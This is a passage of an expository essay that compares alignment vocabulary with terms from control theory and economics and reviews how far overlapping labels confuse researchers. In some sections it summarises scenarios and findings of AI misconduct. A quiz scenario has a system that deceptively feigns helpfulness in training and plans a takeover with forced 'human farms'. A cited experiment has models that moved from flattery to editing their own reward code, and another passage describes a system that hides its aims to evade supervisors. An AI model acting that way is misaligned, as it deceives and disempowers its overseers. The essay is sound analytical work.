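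Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took on almost the same task: characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, but for decision problems made up of states and actions instead of linear equations. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter on robotics, credits Kalman and keeps the older name, "inverse optimal control". It calls "inverse reinforcement learning" somewhat misleading because researchers usually assume they know how the controlled system behaves, whereas reinforcement learning treats that system as unknown. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats the two methods as solving parts of one general problem. Both names refer to the same idea, though a few writers reserve "inverse optimal control" for learning a person's policy rather than the objective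 behind it.

Value learning, in which a machine infers what people want and then pursues it, only partly matches earlier work in control theory. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to know what human operators were optimizing, not to have a machine pursue it, and their own calculations were inconclusive. They also described a 1962 experiment by Roig in which people doing a tracking task scored about as well as a heavily constrained optimal controller, but their moment-to-moment records differed from the controller's. The similar scores didn't show that the people and the controller were minimizing the same thing, which is a reason for caution in value learning. A thesis by Park comes closer, since it uses the inverse problem to choose an index that reflects a policy maker's preferences about the economy.

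### Robust and dual control

Engineers can design the heating unit to work in different buildings if they know how much buildings vary. If *b* is between 0.5 and 1.5, setting *k* to 1 instead of 1.6 keeps the multiplier between −0.5 and 0.5, so each correction at least halves the gap in any of these buildings. The drawback is that each correction in the flat now removes less than the four fifths of the gap that the old controller removed.

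Robust control generalizes this calculation. The designer specifies a range of possible plants or disturbances and looks for a controller that performs acceptably across the whole range. *An Invitation to Imitation* contrasts control theorists, who often require a controller to be good for every possible input, with learning researchers, who accept good average performance on the inputs that actually occur.

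The weaker standard causes trouble when a learner's own actions decide what it sees next. Suppose a program copies a driver and errs in 1 per cent of the driver's situations. If each error had no effect on later decisions, the program would make about one mistake in 100 decisions. But a wrong turn gives it a view of the road the driver never had, which leads to more errors. The general bound on mistakes grows with the square of the number of decisions, so here it is on the order of 100. In a driving game, plain imitation failed three or four times a lap. When a teacher supplied corrections for situations the program itself had got into, failures fell almost to zero with the same number of examples.

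Minimax regret, the training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried against goal misgeneralization, optimizes for the worst case, as robust control does. But robust control covers only part of the alignment problem. It deals with what Mikulik called the robustness of capabilities and takes the target as given, so a robust version of the misplaced thermostat would still keep every building four degrees too cold.

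In the early 1960s the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied controllers that must learn about a system while controlling it. He called this dual control, because each action both moves the system and reveals how it responds. Controlling and learning can conflict. If a room is already at 20 degrees, the best immediate action is to do nothing, but doing nothing gives the unit no information about *b*. A short burst of heat makes the room slightly less comfortable, but it makes later corrections more accurate.

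An AI system that asks a person what she wants before it acts makes a similar trade, accepting a delay so that it can act on better information. Alignment researchers usually call this "active learning", a machine-learning term, and don't mention Feldbaum. The match is partial because Feldbaum assumed a known cost function and an uncertain plant, whereas here the cost function itself is uncertain and no sensor can measure it.

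### Teams and assistance games

Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, removes the conflict of interest from the principal-agent problem. The members of a team want the same outcome, but each knows something the others don't, and the problem is to find the rule each should follow. Control engineers study the same problem as decentralized control. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a small example with two controllers in which the best rule isn't linear, even though the system is. One reason is that the first controller's action can carry information to the second.

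Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined alignment itself as a team problem of this kind, which researchers now also call an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) writes the reward as

*r*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*)

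where *s* is the state of the world, *a*_H and *a*_R are the two players' actions, and *θ* is the objective. The robot has to infer *θ* from what the human does, so the human has a reason to behave informatively.

Suppose a cook wants to make soup, and a robot helper knows only that she wants either soup or salad. Both need tomatoes, but only soup needs onions. Working alone, she might as well start with the tomatoes. With the robot watching, she does better to pick up the onion first, because it shows the robot which dish she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that behaviour that is optimal for a person in isolation is suboptimal in a game where a robot must learn her goal in order to help. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if alone, so it does not account for this.

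*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the two approaches on a simulated cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. The cooperative solutions achieved higher reward because the human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. Since these solutions were calculated, the gain depends on a person teaching as well as the calculation assumes. The paper acknowledges that the method is still far from handling the real world.

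An assistance game is formally a team problem in which only one member knows the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on a 2013 result from decentralized control to show that finding the best joint policy reduces to a standard problem of acting when part of the state is hidden. The older theory supplied much of the mathematics, but making the goal itself the hidden information, and calling the result alignment, was new.

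### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby gave their paper a title that promises more than they proved. In their setting, events *S* in a system and events *R* in a regulator together determine an outcome *Z*:

*Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*)

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" defines successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome *Z*, a measure of its unpredictability, as low as possible. Its theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action *R* by a fixed mapping from the system's state *S*, written *R* = *h*(*S*).

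The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more likely outcome would make the result more predictable, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

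The "model" in the title is only this mapping. A heater with the rule "high on cold days, low on mild days" has one, and so does any lookup table. The theorem gives no reason to think that a capable policy contains a simulation of the world, let alone that it runs a search like a mesa-optimizer. Entropy also doesn't depend on the target, so by this measure a room always at 16 degrees is as well regulated as one always at 20.

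Conant and Ashby noted that if the system changes over time, the mapping has to change with it, which fits what alignment researchers say about distribution shift. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* places the theorem in the history of complex-systems research. In alignment, John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem in 2021 by requiring the regulator to store information before its task is revealed. His version supports the idea of an internal model better than the original, which is a partial match at most.

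### A target that nobody can read

Engineers can always look up the thermostat's target, because it is set on a dial. Adaptive controllers, which retune themselves while they run, change numbers such as *k* but not the target. A trained policy has no separate setting where engineers could look up its target.

Suppose engineers train a heating policy that receives the room and radiator temperatures, and they reward it for keeping the room at 20 degrees. In every training building, the radiator is at 45 degrees whenever the room is at 20, and the policy learns to hold the radiator at 45. In a draughty building, it still does this skilfully, but the room stays at 16. The policy fails even though the thermometer is in the right place, the reward is correct and the controller is stable.

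If the policy were a simple linear rule, an engineer could find the fault by reading it:

power = *m*(20 − room) + *n*(45 − radiator)

When *m* is zero, the policy does not depend on the room. A network with millions of parameters has no single coefficient to check, and its behaviour in the training buildings is consistent with both targets. Kalman's inverse problem is the closest control theory comes to a diagnosis, but he started from a complete linear control law. Goal misgeneralization in such a network has no direct precedent among these ideas.

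Control theory already had a partial precedent for mesa-optimizers. Engineers have long built controllers that search, using a method called model predictive control, in which the controller compares possible plans at every step and acts on the best one. The precedent is only partial because an engineer writes the cost function for this search, whereas nobody writes the one a mesa-optimizer uses.

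### The case for formal control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment. He thinks that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and lacks the formal guarantees that control engineers expect of other systems. He also wants a clearer account of where each safeguard acts, and proposes a ten-layer stack, from physical hardware to society. The word "control" is ambiguous here, because "AI control" already names a separate line of work on safeguards that should hold when a model tries to subvert them.

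In a toy example, he treats training as a plant to be steered:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *u*ₜ + *ξ*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *c*·*w*ₜ + *v*ₜ

The vector *w* holds the model's parameters, *u* is the update that training applies, and *ξ* and *v* are noise. The number *y* is a measured safety score, such as toxicity, which should stay near a target. Standard theory gives the best way to estimate the parameters from the score and to adjust them, but only if the score depends linearly on the parameters through a vector *c* that the engineers know. Part of the example also penalizes distance from an ideal setting of the parameters, but a developer who knew that setting could use it directly.

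The toxicity score is also a reading, and it may be as misleading as the thermometer beside the heater. Perrier replies that every method based on optimization faces this problem, and that robust and game-theoretic techniques can allow for attempts to game a specification. They can if someone can bound the error. An owner who knows that the thermometer reads three to five degrees too high can set the dial to 24 and guarantee a room between 19 and 21, but nobody has a comparable bound for most rewards.

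Other critics say that large models are too complex for this kind of analysis. Perrier answers that stochastic control was made for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. Großmann doesn't discuss Perrier's proposal, but he doubts that general guarantees are possible. He cites proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. He also cites proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

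These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that engineers may solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. Perrier expects high-probability bounds under stated assumptions more often than absolute guarantees. They still disagree about how much of a model's real use such assumptions could cover.

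## What do overlapping names cost readers?

Several alignment labels mean much the same as another alignment label or an older term from economics or control theory. This overlap matters only if it causes problems for readers. They might misdiagnose a failure, spend time arguing about definitions, miss work published under another name, or use the same word to mean different things. The evidence for these problems ranges from a quiz of just over ten people to a study of over 21,000 scientific articles, and the larger studies are mostly about other fields.

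### A quiz for alignment researchers

The most direct evidence comes from Rohin Shah, who gave a quiz to a group of more than ten full-time alignment researchers and published the result in January 2023. The quiz is about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each one, and the system earns a reward if they merge it. During training, they always judge correctly whether a pull request is useful. After its release, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

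Most of the group called this outer misalignment. Shah also asked about a longer version of the story, in which the system had noticed it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms. Almost everyone called this version inner misalignment.

But the longer version is the short one with more detail, so anyone who is sure that the longer version describes inner misalignment should have said the same of the short one, or called it ambiguous. Shah concluded that most researchers' intuitive judgements about the two terms are confused.

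A more charitable explanation is that the extra detail may have given people good reason to change their diagnosis. A researcher might have answered "outer" as a best guess about the short version, then reconsidered after learning more. One commenter on the quiz described roughly that reasoning. Shah had considered this explanation but bet against it, because he expected most people to find the deceptive version fairly likely once they had heard the short one. The other comments suggest that time to think doesn't produce agreement. One commenter classed both versions as mainly a problem with the reward, another called both inner misalignment, and a third saw both kinds of failure in each.

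The quiz was small and informal, and Shah gave no exact counts. People changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, and he was much less confident that researchers stay confused when they have time. The quiz is fair evidence that experts classify hard cases inconsistently at first sight, but not that anyone has repaired the wrong part of a system as a result.

### Why sorting rules leave cases open

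Shah considered three rules for sorting failures. One, which separated the scanning robot from the east-gate robot, compares the ideal, design and revealed objectives. To apply it here, we have to say what the design objective was. The failure is inner if the objective was "write code that a programmer judges useful", because the farms depart from it, but outer if it was "write code that a programmer merges", because the farms satisfy it. The two objectives agreed throughout training, because the programmers merged exactly the useful pull requests. They differ only in situations that never came up, so whether the failure is inner or outer depends on what rewards people would have given in those situations.

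CoinRun avoids this difficulty because its reward function is a program, so anyone can check what it would award in a new level. A commenter objected that developers can often find this out for other systems by asking the human raters or running the reward model. His own objection was that rewards nobody gave do not influence the system, which is also the reasoning behind Shah's reading of inner alignment.

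Shah's next rule classifies a failure only by the feedback that the system received. The failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalised poorly from it. Developers can then tell from the label what to fix, but they still have to decide what counts as good feedback. It could mean rewarding any useful code, or only useful code that the system wrote for the right reasons. By the stricter standard, the programmers in the longer version gave bad feedback every time they rewarded the trick.

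| Rule | Short version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Compare objectives; the design objective is "code that a programmer judges useful" | Inner | Inner |
| Compare objectives; the design objective is "code that a programmer merges" | Outer | Outer |
| Check the feedback; good feedback rewards useful code | Inner | Inner |
| Check the feedback; good feedback also requires the right reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

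None of these rows matches the researchers' most common answers, which were outer for the short version and inner for the longer one. Shah guessed that people call a failure outer when the story is about the training process and inner when it describes the trained model's thinking. Most stories of misalignment involve both, so people can't classify them this way.

The last rule is to look for the root cause, which helps when the rewards were slightly wrong and the system also generalised badly. Shah took this rule from Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), which contains what Ngo calls three and a half definitions.

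Ngo begins with the test used to distinguish the two robots. It scores competent but undesirable behaviour with the original reward function. A high score means outer misalignment and a low score means inner misalignment. The test works well when the new setting resembles the old one. After a large change, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and they can give the same behaviour different scores.

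Ngo's half-step, "Framing 1.5", therefore classifies misbehaviour by its main cause, either incorrect training rewards or inductive biases. One possible measure is how much the engineers would have had to change the rewards to prevent it. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few pieces of training data would have made a big difference, and clearly inner if the biases were so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. Ngo acknowledged that both causes contribute to everything a policy does, and Shah added that there is often no single root cause. The classification can also change as methods improve. If developers learn to reward what happens inside a network as well as what it does, they could prevent more failures by changing the rewards, and those failures would then count as outer.

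The remaining two definitions are less concrete. In one, a goal is something a policy represents internally that closely tracks the policy's estimates of how good an outcome is, so a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. The other covers systems that keep learning after release, and counts bad behaviour as an outer failure if better feedback could easily have corrected the system's goals. Reward tampering doesn't fit well under either "outer" or "inner", and Ngo gives it its own category.

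Ngo encouraged researchers to get comfortable switching between the definitions, since each helps with different questions. That may suit specialists, but some readers struggled. One wrote that the descriptions were too abstract without worked examples, and another asked whether the definitions were meant to cover the same cases.

### Time spent on definitions

Writers have put a good deal of work into explaining these terms. Posts since 2020 whose main purpose is to clarify them include:

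- John Wentworth's argument that some "inner alignment failures" are outer ones (2020)
- Hubinger's definitions of inner alignment and objective robustness (2020)
- Arike's comparison of three readings of inner alignment (2022)
- Ngo's three and a half definitions (2022)
- *Clarifying wireheading terminology*
- Shah's quiz (January 2023)
- *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions (often confuse AI alignment discussions)* (February 2023)
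- *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (May 2023)
- Grietzer and Jha's *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"* (May 2024)
- *Confusion around the term reward hacking*

The list is probably incomplete, but it is good evidence that the terms needed explaining more than once. Ten posts in about six years is not many for a whole field, and some of them, such as Wentworth's, did more than clarify terms, so the list is poor evidence of wasted effort. People may lose more time in conversations where they argue for an hour before noticing that they are using different definitions, but there is no record of those conversations to count.

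### What a search for one name misses

Someone who searches only for "goal misgeneralization" may miss the first version of the CoinRun paper, Mikulik's note on robustness, and older work on shortcut learning and underspecification. They can find most of this work by following references, since the later papers cite the earlier ones. People who rely on keyword searches miss the most, including researchers who survey thousands of papers at once.

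Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, surveyed papers to compare research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which covers topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. To find the papers, they compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law", but not "goal misgeneralization" or "inner misalignment". The survey would have missed a paper that described its subject only by one of those two missing names, unless the paper also mentioned a listed term such as "distributional shift".

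In a test on 75 papers known to be about safety, the word lists caught about 91 per cent and missed seven. The 75 papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the terms, so the lists might miss a larger share of a fresh sample. The study gives totals for whole groups of papers but no counts for individual terms, so we can't tell from it how many papers a search for one alignment label would miss.

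### Old work under new names

The harsher complaint is that AI safety researchers have given new names to existing work. Casper (2023) made this complaint about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*.

Casper's main example is about single artificial neurons, which may respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Safety researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic" and explain it by "superposition", in which a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons. Casper considers this the same problem as "entanglement", and he traces research under that name to a 2012 paper by Bengio and colleagues. By 2022 there was enough research on entanglement for a survey. He says that two influential papers from 2017 and 2020 hardly engaged with this research, although their writers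 seem to have known about it. In 2022 a safety group proposed making the neurons in a layer compete to keep concepts apart. Casper points out that the idea was old, and that even AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had used a form of it.

Some readers agreed with Casper, and one reported seeing the same thing in alignment work on inverse reinforcement learning. Others thought he had merged different things. Casper calls detecting deceptive alignment almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a trigger-activated behaviour that an attacker hides in a model. A critic replied that a deceptive model need not behave very differently from an honest one, so a method that looks for a sudden change in behaviour could miss it. If the critic is right, the two labels cover different cases and are not redundant.

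Another critic wanted examples of confusion that had wasted time. He argued that groups in a large field normally use different words, and that two people who publish on the same idea have seldom done the same technical work. His request for examples is reasonable. Casper shows that the papers gave too little credit and that useful methods already existed, but he doesn't identify an experiment that someone repeated because the name had changed.

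*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how interpretability researchers overlooked each other's work. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight which pixels matter most. When the group around him turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying the insides of such models with similar aims. Until mid-2023 the group shared most of its work on blogs and forums, and many of the established researchers didn't know it was there. Popular tutorials for beginners started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. One guide credited a technique called activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

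Established researchers complained in public. One wrote that a new paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. The researchers were posting on social media and had their own credit at stake, but they named specific omissions that readers can check.

It is less clear that the new name caused the omissions. The two groups met at different events, published in different places and had entered the field for different reasons, so they might well have missed each other's work even with a shared vocabulary. Many of the established researchers later began to call their own work "mechanistic" too, partly because students and funders were interested in such work. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this didn't fully unite the two groups, which supports the view that more than a name divided them. The wider use also gave the word four meanings. Depending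 on the speaker, "mechanistic" may require a claim about causes, include any inspection of a model's insides, refer to work by one community, or cover all interpretability research.

The safety and ethics study supports a similar conclusion about communities, but its evidence is weaker than its headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. They also counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. The share was 16.9 per cent for pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random. But it was only 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than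 to each other.

They sorted the papers by vocabulary and then measured who writes papers together, not who reads or cites whom. The result shows that people who use the two sets of words seldom collaborate, but it doesn't show whether the difference in vocabulary is the reason.

### Jargon and duplicate names in other fields

In a larger study outside AI, *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles on cave research. They found that articles with a larger share of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations. They chose caves because anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists all work there and bring their own terms, according to Firstpost's *Does scientific jargon confuse confound you*. Alignment similarly borrows terms from machine learning, philosophy, economics and control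 theory.

Little else in the study applies to overlapping names. It measured how much jargon a paper contains, not whether two terms mean the same thing, and "goal misgeneralization" is as much jargon as "objective robustness". The finding is also a correlation, and a very specialised topic may give an article both more jargon and fewer possible readers. Finally, a lost citation harms the writer, and we can only infer from it that some reader missed something useful.

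Related studies of writing and citations don't all agree, so they are weak evidence about alignment terms. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a 2024 guide for researchers, says that papers with more common terms in their abstracts tend to receive more citations, and that these terms help papers turn up in database searches. But *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested the usual advice on writing abstracts and found that following half of it, including the advice to be brief and clear, was associated with fewer citations.

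Psychology is a closer comparison because its researchers study duplicate names directly. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata used language models to turn the wording of thousands of questionnaire items and hundreds of scales into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. These numbers predicted how different measures were related in practice. They could also be used to detect jingle and jangle automatically and to produce a shorter set of traits.

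Psychologists have difficulty choosing a measure to describe, predict or change behaviour when it is unclear which label goes with which measure. An engineer who wants a test for "reward hacking" has the same difficulty, because a test for cheating on prompts may reveal nothing about a flawed training reward.

Copying the method would be risky. Psychologists can check its suggestions against people's answers to questionnaires, but alignment researchers have little comparable data. *What are we really measuring?* (2026) also warns that questionnaire items can group together because of shared wording, even when they have no psychology in common. A program that compared alignment definitions might merge "reward hacking" with "reward tampering" because their definitions use many of the same words, although engineers need to know which one they face.

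### Three meanings of "AI alignment"

The field's name, "AI alignment", may cause more trouble than any label within the field. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that researchers use the term for three different ideals, which differ in both what should be aligned and what it should be aligned with.

| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what | Example of a failure |
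|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions | A chatbot invents facts |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, in its social setting | An outside moral standard | A recommender wins more clicks but polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | What very capable future systems optimize for | Outcomes that don't include a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

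The recommender could be a complete success by the standard of task reliability if its developers wanted clicks. Jha and colleagues go further and argue that work towards one ideal can set back another. For instance, better factual accuracy may benefit society by stopping a chatbot from spreading misinformation, but it may also make a badly aligned system more aware of its situation and so better at evading its supervisors.

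They say the confusion could matter in practice under the European Union's AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish between the three ideals in its provisions on auditing. An official worried about a system that could copy itself might therefore commission an audit that looks for demographic bias, or the other way round. They give no example of this happening.

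The three ideals could be parts of a single ideal even if helping one sometimes harms another. Jha and colleagues argue that such conflicts rule this out, but people look for cars that are both safe and economical, even though a heavier frame can make a car safer and increase its fuel use. Jha and colleagues' argument does show that a bare claim to have "improved alignment" doesn't tell readers which ideal improved.

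The paper also considers the objection that it has no surveys, interviews or keyword counts, and answers that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can count anything. That order is sensible, but it means the paper identifies a possible problem for readers without measuring it. A mistake in the paper also shows how easily a reader can confuse two similar measures. The paper cites Roytburg and Miller for evidence about citations, but their study analysed co-authorship.

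### The case that the costs are small

One could argue that overlapping names cause readers little trouble. The researchers in Shah's quiz changed their minds after only a short discussion. Shah regards CoastRunners and CoinRun as clear cases, even if others are harder to classify. A footnote was enough to explain the change from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization".

This defence works best for specialists and for synonyms. Everyone who took the quiz already worked on alignment full time, so the results are weak evidence about students, journalists or officials who meet the terms without a colleague to correct them. Synonyms are also the easier problem, because readers know to look up an unfamiliar name but may not notice when a familiar one is used in a new sense, as in the chess study.

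## What has been tried to reduce the confusion, and when is a new name worth having?

Researchers have tried redefining, formalising, replacing and avoiding the labels. It is hard to say how much any of this helped readers, so the best available evidence is what other writers did afterwards.

By that measure, the most successful change was when Langosco and his co-authors replaced their own term, "objective robustness", with "goal misgeneralization". The old name then mostly disappeared from new work. It helped that the old name was only about two years old and that both teams agreed on what the agents had done.

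Hubinger had less success when he restricted "inner alignment" to mesa-optimizers in 2020. Although he had helped introduce the term, Shah and colleagues were still using "inner misalignment" in the broad sense two years later. People can keep reading the original paper after its author changes his mind, so a redefinition may only add another sense to the term.

Formal definitions have had a similar effect. Skalse and colleagues gave "hackable" an exact meaning so they could prove their theorems. Laidlaw and colleagues then published a different formal definition of reward hacking in 2024, and a year later METR applied the term to cheating on tests that gave the models no reward.

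### Describing the fault instead

After his quiz, Rohin Shah advised researchers to talk about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data instead of sorting failures into "outer" and "inner". An engineer could say that the scanning robot's reward counted repeat scans, or that every training parcel for the east-gate robot was labelled "east", and her colleagues would know what to change.

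Shah thought the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" had grown out of a useful way to plan. Developers first decide what counts as good feedback. Second, they build a process that provides it. Third, they look for new situations in which the system would behave badly, and correct its behaviour there. The second step is roughly what people mean by outer alignment and the third is roughly inner alignment, but nobody has to assign a failure to one or the other.

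A commenter thought the labels "inner" and "outer" still worked where developers judge only a system's behaviour. He would call a failure inner if the system never earned a reward in training for doing something its programmers didn't want. Shah agreed that this definition was clear but doubted its usefulness, because he thought most failures were a mixture of the two. He asked how many pieces of bad feedback it would take to make a failure "outer".

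Plain descriptions are hard to search for. A search for "specification gaming" will miss a paper that describes the failure only as "the reward counted repeat scans".

### Google DeepMind's two sources of misalignment

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, kept two of the existing names and organised a research plan around them. Their paper sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It gives two possible sources of misalignment:

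- Specification gaming occurs when the specification used to design a system is flawed, for example because the reward function or training data encourage something the designers don't want.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces undesired outputs in new situations.

These definitions don't mention outer or inner alignment, although Rohin Shah's 2022 paper had used those terms almost as synonyms for the same two failures.

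Each source has its own line of research. "Amplified oversight" is meant to reduce specification gaming by using AI to help people give better feedback. A lawyer, for instance, would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI could point to a few suspicious lines for her to judge. "Robust training" deals with bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations by training the system on a wider range of inputs. This division closely follows the second and third steps of Shah's earlier plan.

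The paper also allows one failure to have both sources, whereas researchers who took Shah's quiz had to choose between "outer", "inner" and "ambiguous". In one of its scenarios, an AI system that writes code is rewarded for how many of its changes the company deploys, and it learns to get changes deployed instead of writing good code. The paper lists both a flawed reward and a flawed goal as possible reasons. It also cites an experiment in which models that had learned minor specification gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to alter their own reward code, which the paper attributes to a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

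The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues uses "misalignment" only for harm that a system "knowingly" causes. Knowing includes anything the system could in principle have predicted, even if it can't put it into words. Under this definition, a chatbot that jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral has made a "mistake" and isn't misaligned.

The paper also attributes goal misgeneralization to an incomplete specification, whereas the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues stresses that it can happen when the specification is correct. Both are true of the east-gate robot, but a reader comparing the two papers could think they disagree.

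*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has two categories, "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralization", like the DeepMind scheme published the same year, but it divides failures between them differently. It connects underspecification with the first category, while DeepMind connects it with the second. It also says reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, although Skalse and colleagues had treated it as a special case of reward hacking.

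### Official reports and glossaries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written largely for policymakers, also uses "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". It defines the first as a developer or user giving a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. This is broader than a flawed training reward, because a user's badly worded prompt would also count. Its example of goal misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is the CoinRun agent.

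The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced a glossary for organisations in every sector that want to use AI responsibly. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) explains why and how NIST developed it. NIST's *Glossary* page describes the glossary as a beta spreadsheet, with a final version to follow. A glossary helps more with unfamiliar terms, such as "mesa-optimizer", than with familiar ones used in a new sense, such as "reward hacking".

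### How much is a standard taxonomy worth?

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts which projects would do most for AI security, which covers protecting AI systems from attack and containing agents that might cause harm. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" came ninth on the published list of cost-effective projects. It was tenth by raw score, but the list omits a higher-scoring project that also appears among the ten most important. The taxonomy was not among those ten.

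Fourteen experts attended a workshop where they rated the importance of projects from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted existing efforts. The team converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy scored 15.2 for importance, about a third of the top score of 46.9, which went to a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. But the taxonomy scored higher than the strategy for cost-effectiveness, 0.51 compared with 0.18, because it did much better on the combination of effort and existing work.

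The published average and spread imply that ten people rated the taxonomy and only one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its average importance would have fallen from 15.2 to 6.2, and it would have missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

The proposal is mainly about broad words such as "AI security", "control" and "alignment", so the score doesn't show how valuable clearer failure labels would be. Some of its advice also applies to failure labels. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether different audiences understand a proposed definition, and recording real disagreements instead of trying to remove them with terminology. They also warn that standardising too early could suppress useful differences in approach.

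### The case for a new name

The best reason to coin a term is that people who use the old one keep assuming something that may be false. "Objective robustness failure" let researchers report the CoinRun result without implying that they had found an internal search. A new name can also cover more cases than the old one. "Goal misgeneralization" applies to a language model that learns from ten examples in a prompt, and "specification gaming" applies to evolutionary algorithms that have no reward function.

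A new name may also help an idea reach people who wouldn't read the earlier work. Machine learning researchers already study generalization and robustness, and Shah and colleagues introduced goal misgeneralization as a specific form of robustness failure. The term has since spread from alignment papers to an international report for policymakers. The wording may have helped, but so may the memorable experiments and DeepMind's prominence, and nobody can tell how much each contributed just from who used the term.

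A new name can separate failures that need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using two learned parts. Its transition model predicts the result of each action, and its reward model scores the predicted results. A better transition model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but it can make matters worse if the reward model rewards the wrong goal. Mikulik made the same point about robust capabilities.

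### The case against

Old names stay in old papers, so readers have one more term to learn even when a new name successfully replaces an old one. The scanning robot's failure could already be called by at least nine names: outer misalignment, specification gaming, reward hacking, reward gaming, proxy gaming, perverse instantiation, reward misspecification, goal misspecification and misspecified-reward exploitation. Several people who added to this list were trying to make the subject clearer.

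A new term can also become less precise as other people paraphrase it. The table applies four accounts of goal misgeneralization to two of the earlier robots. One robot takes every parcel east because its camera can't detect the ink on the new labels, and the other hits a shelf because the floor is shiny.

| Source | What the account requires | Robot that can't see the ink | Robot that hits the shelf |
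|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | The system could do the intended task, but its behaviour fits another goal | No | No |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | An unintended goal fits the training data but gives undesired outputs in new situations | Yes | No |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | A goal seems correct in training but proves wrong in use | Yes | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data | Yes | Arguably |

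The shorter versions are easier to read, and their writers probably didn't intend to change the meaning. But they leave out the condition that let an engineer know to replace the camera instead of adding more training parcels.

Researchers may also coin too many terms because they get credit for it. A paper that introduces a name gets cited for it, while someone who finds that an old name will do gets no comparable reward. This explanation is plausible, but measuring the incentive would take a study of citations. Researchers can resist it, as Langosco and his co-authors did when they gave up their own term.

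On balance, a new name is worth coining when it changes which cases people group together or what they do about them. Wanting a clearer word for the same thing is a much weaker reason, because the old word will stay in use.

### A test for authors

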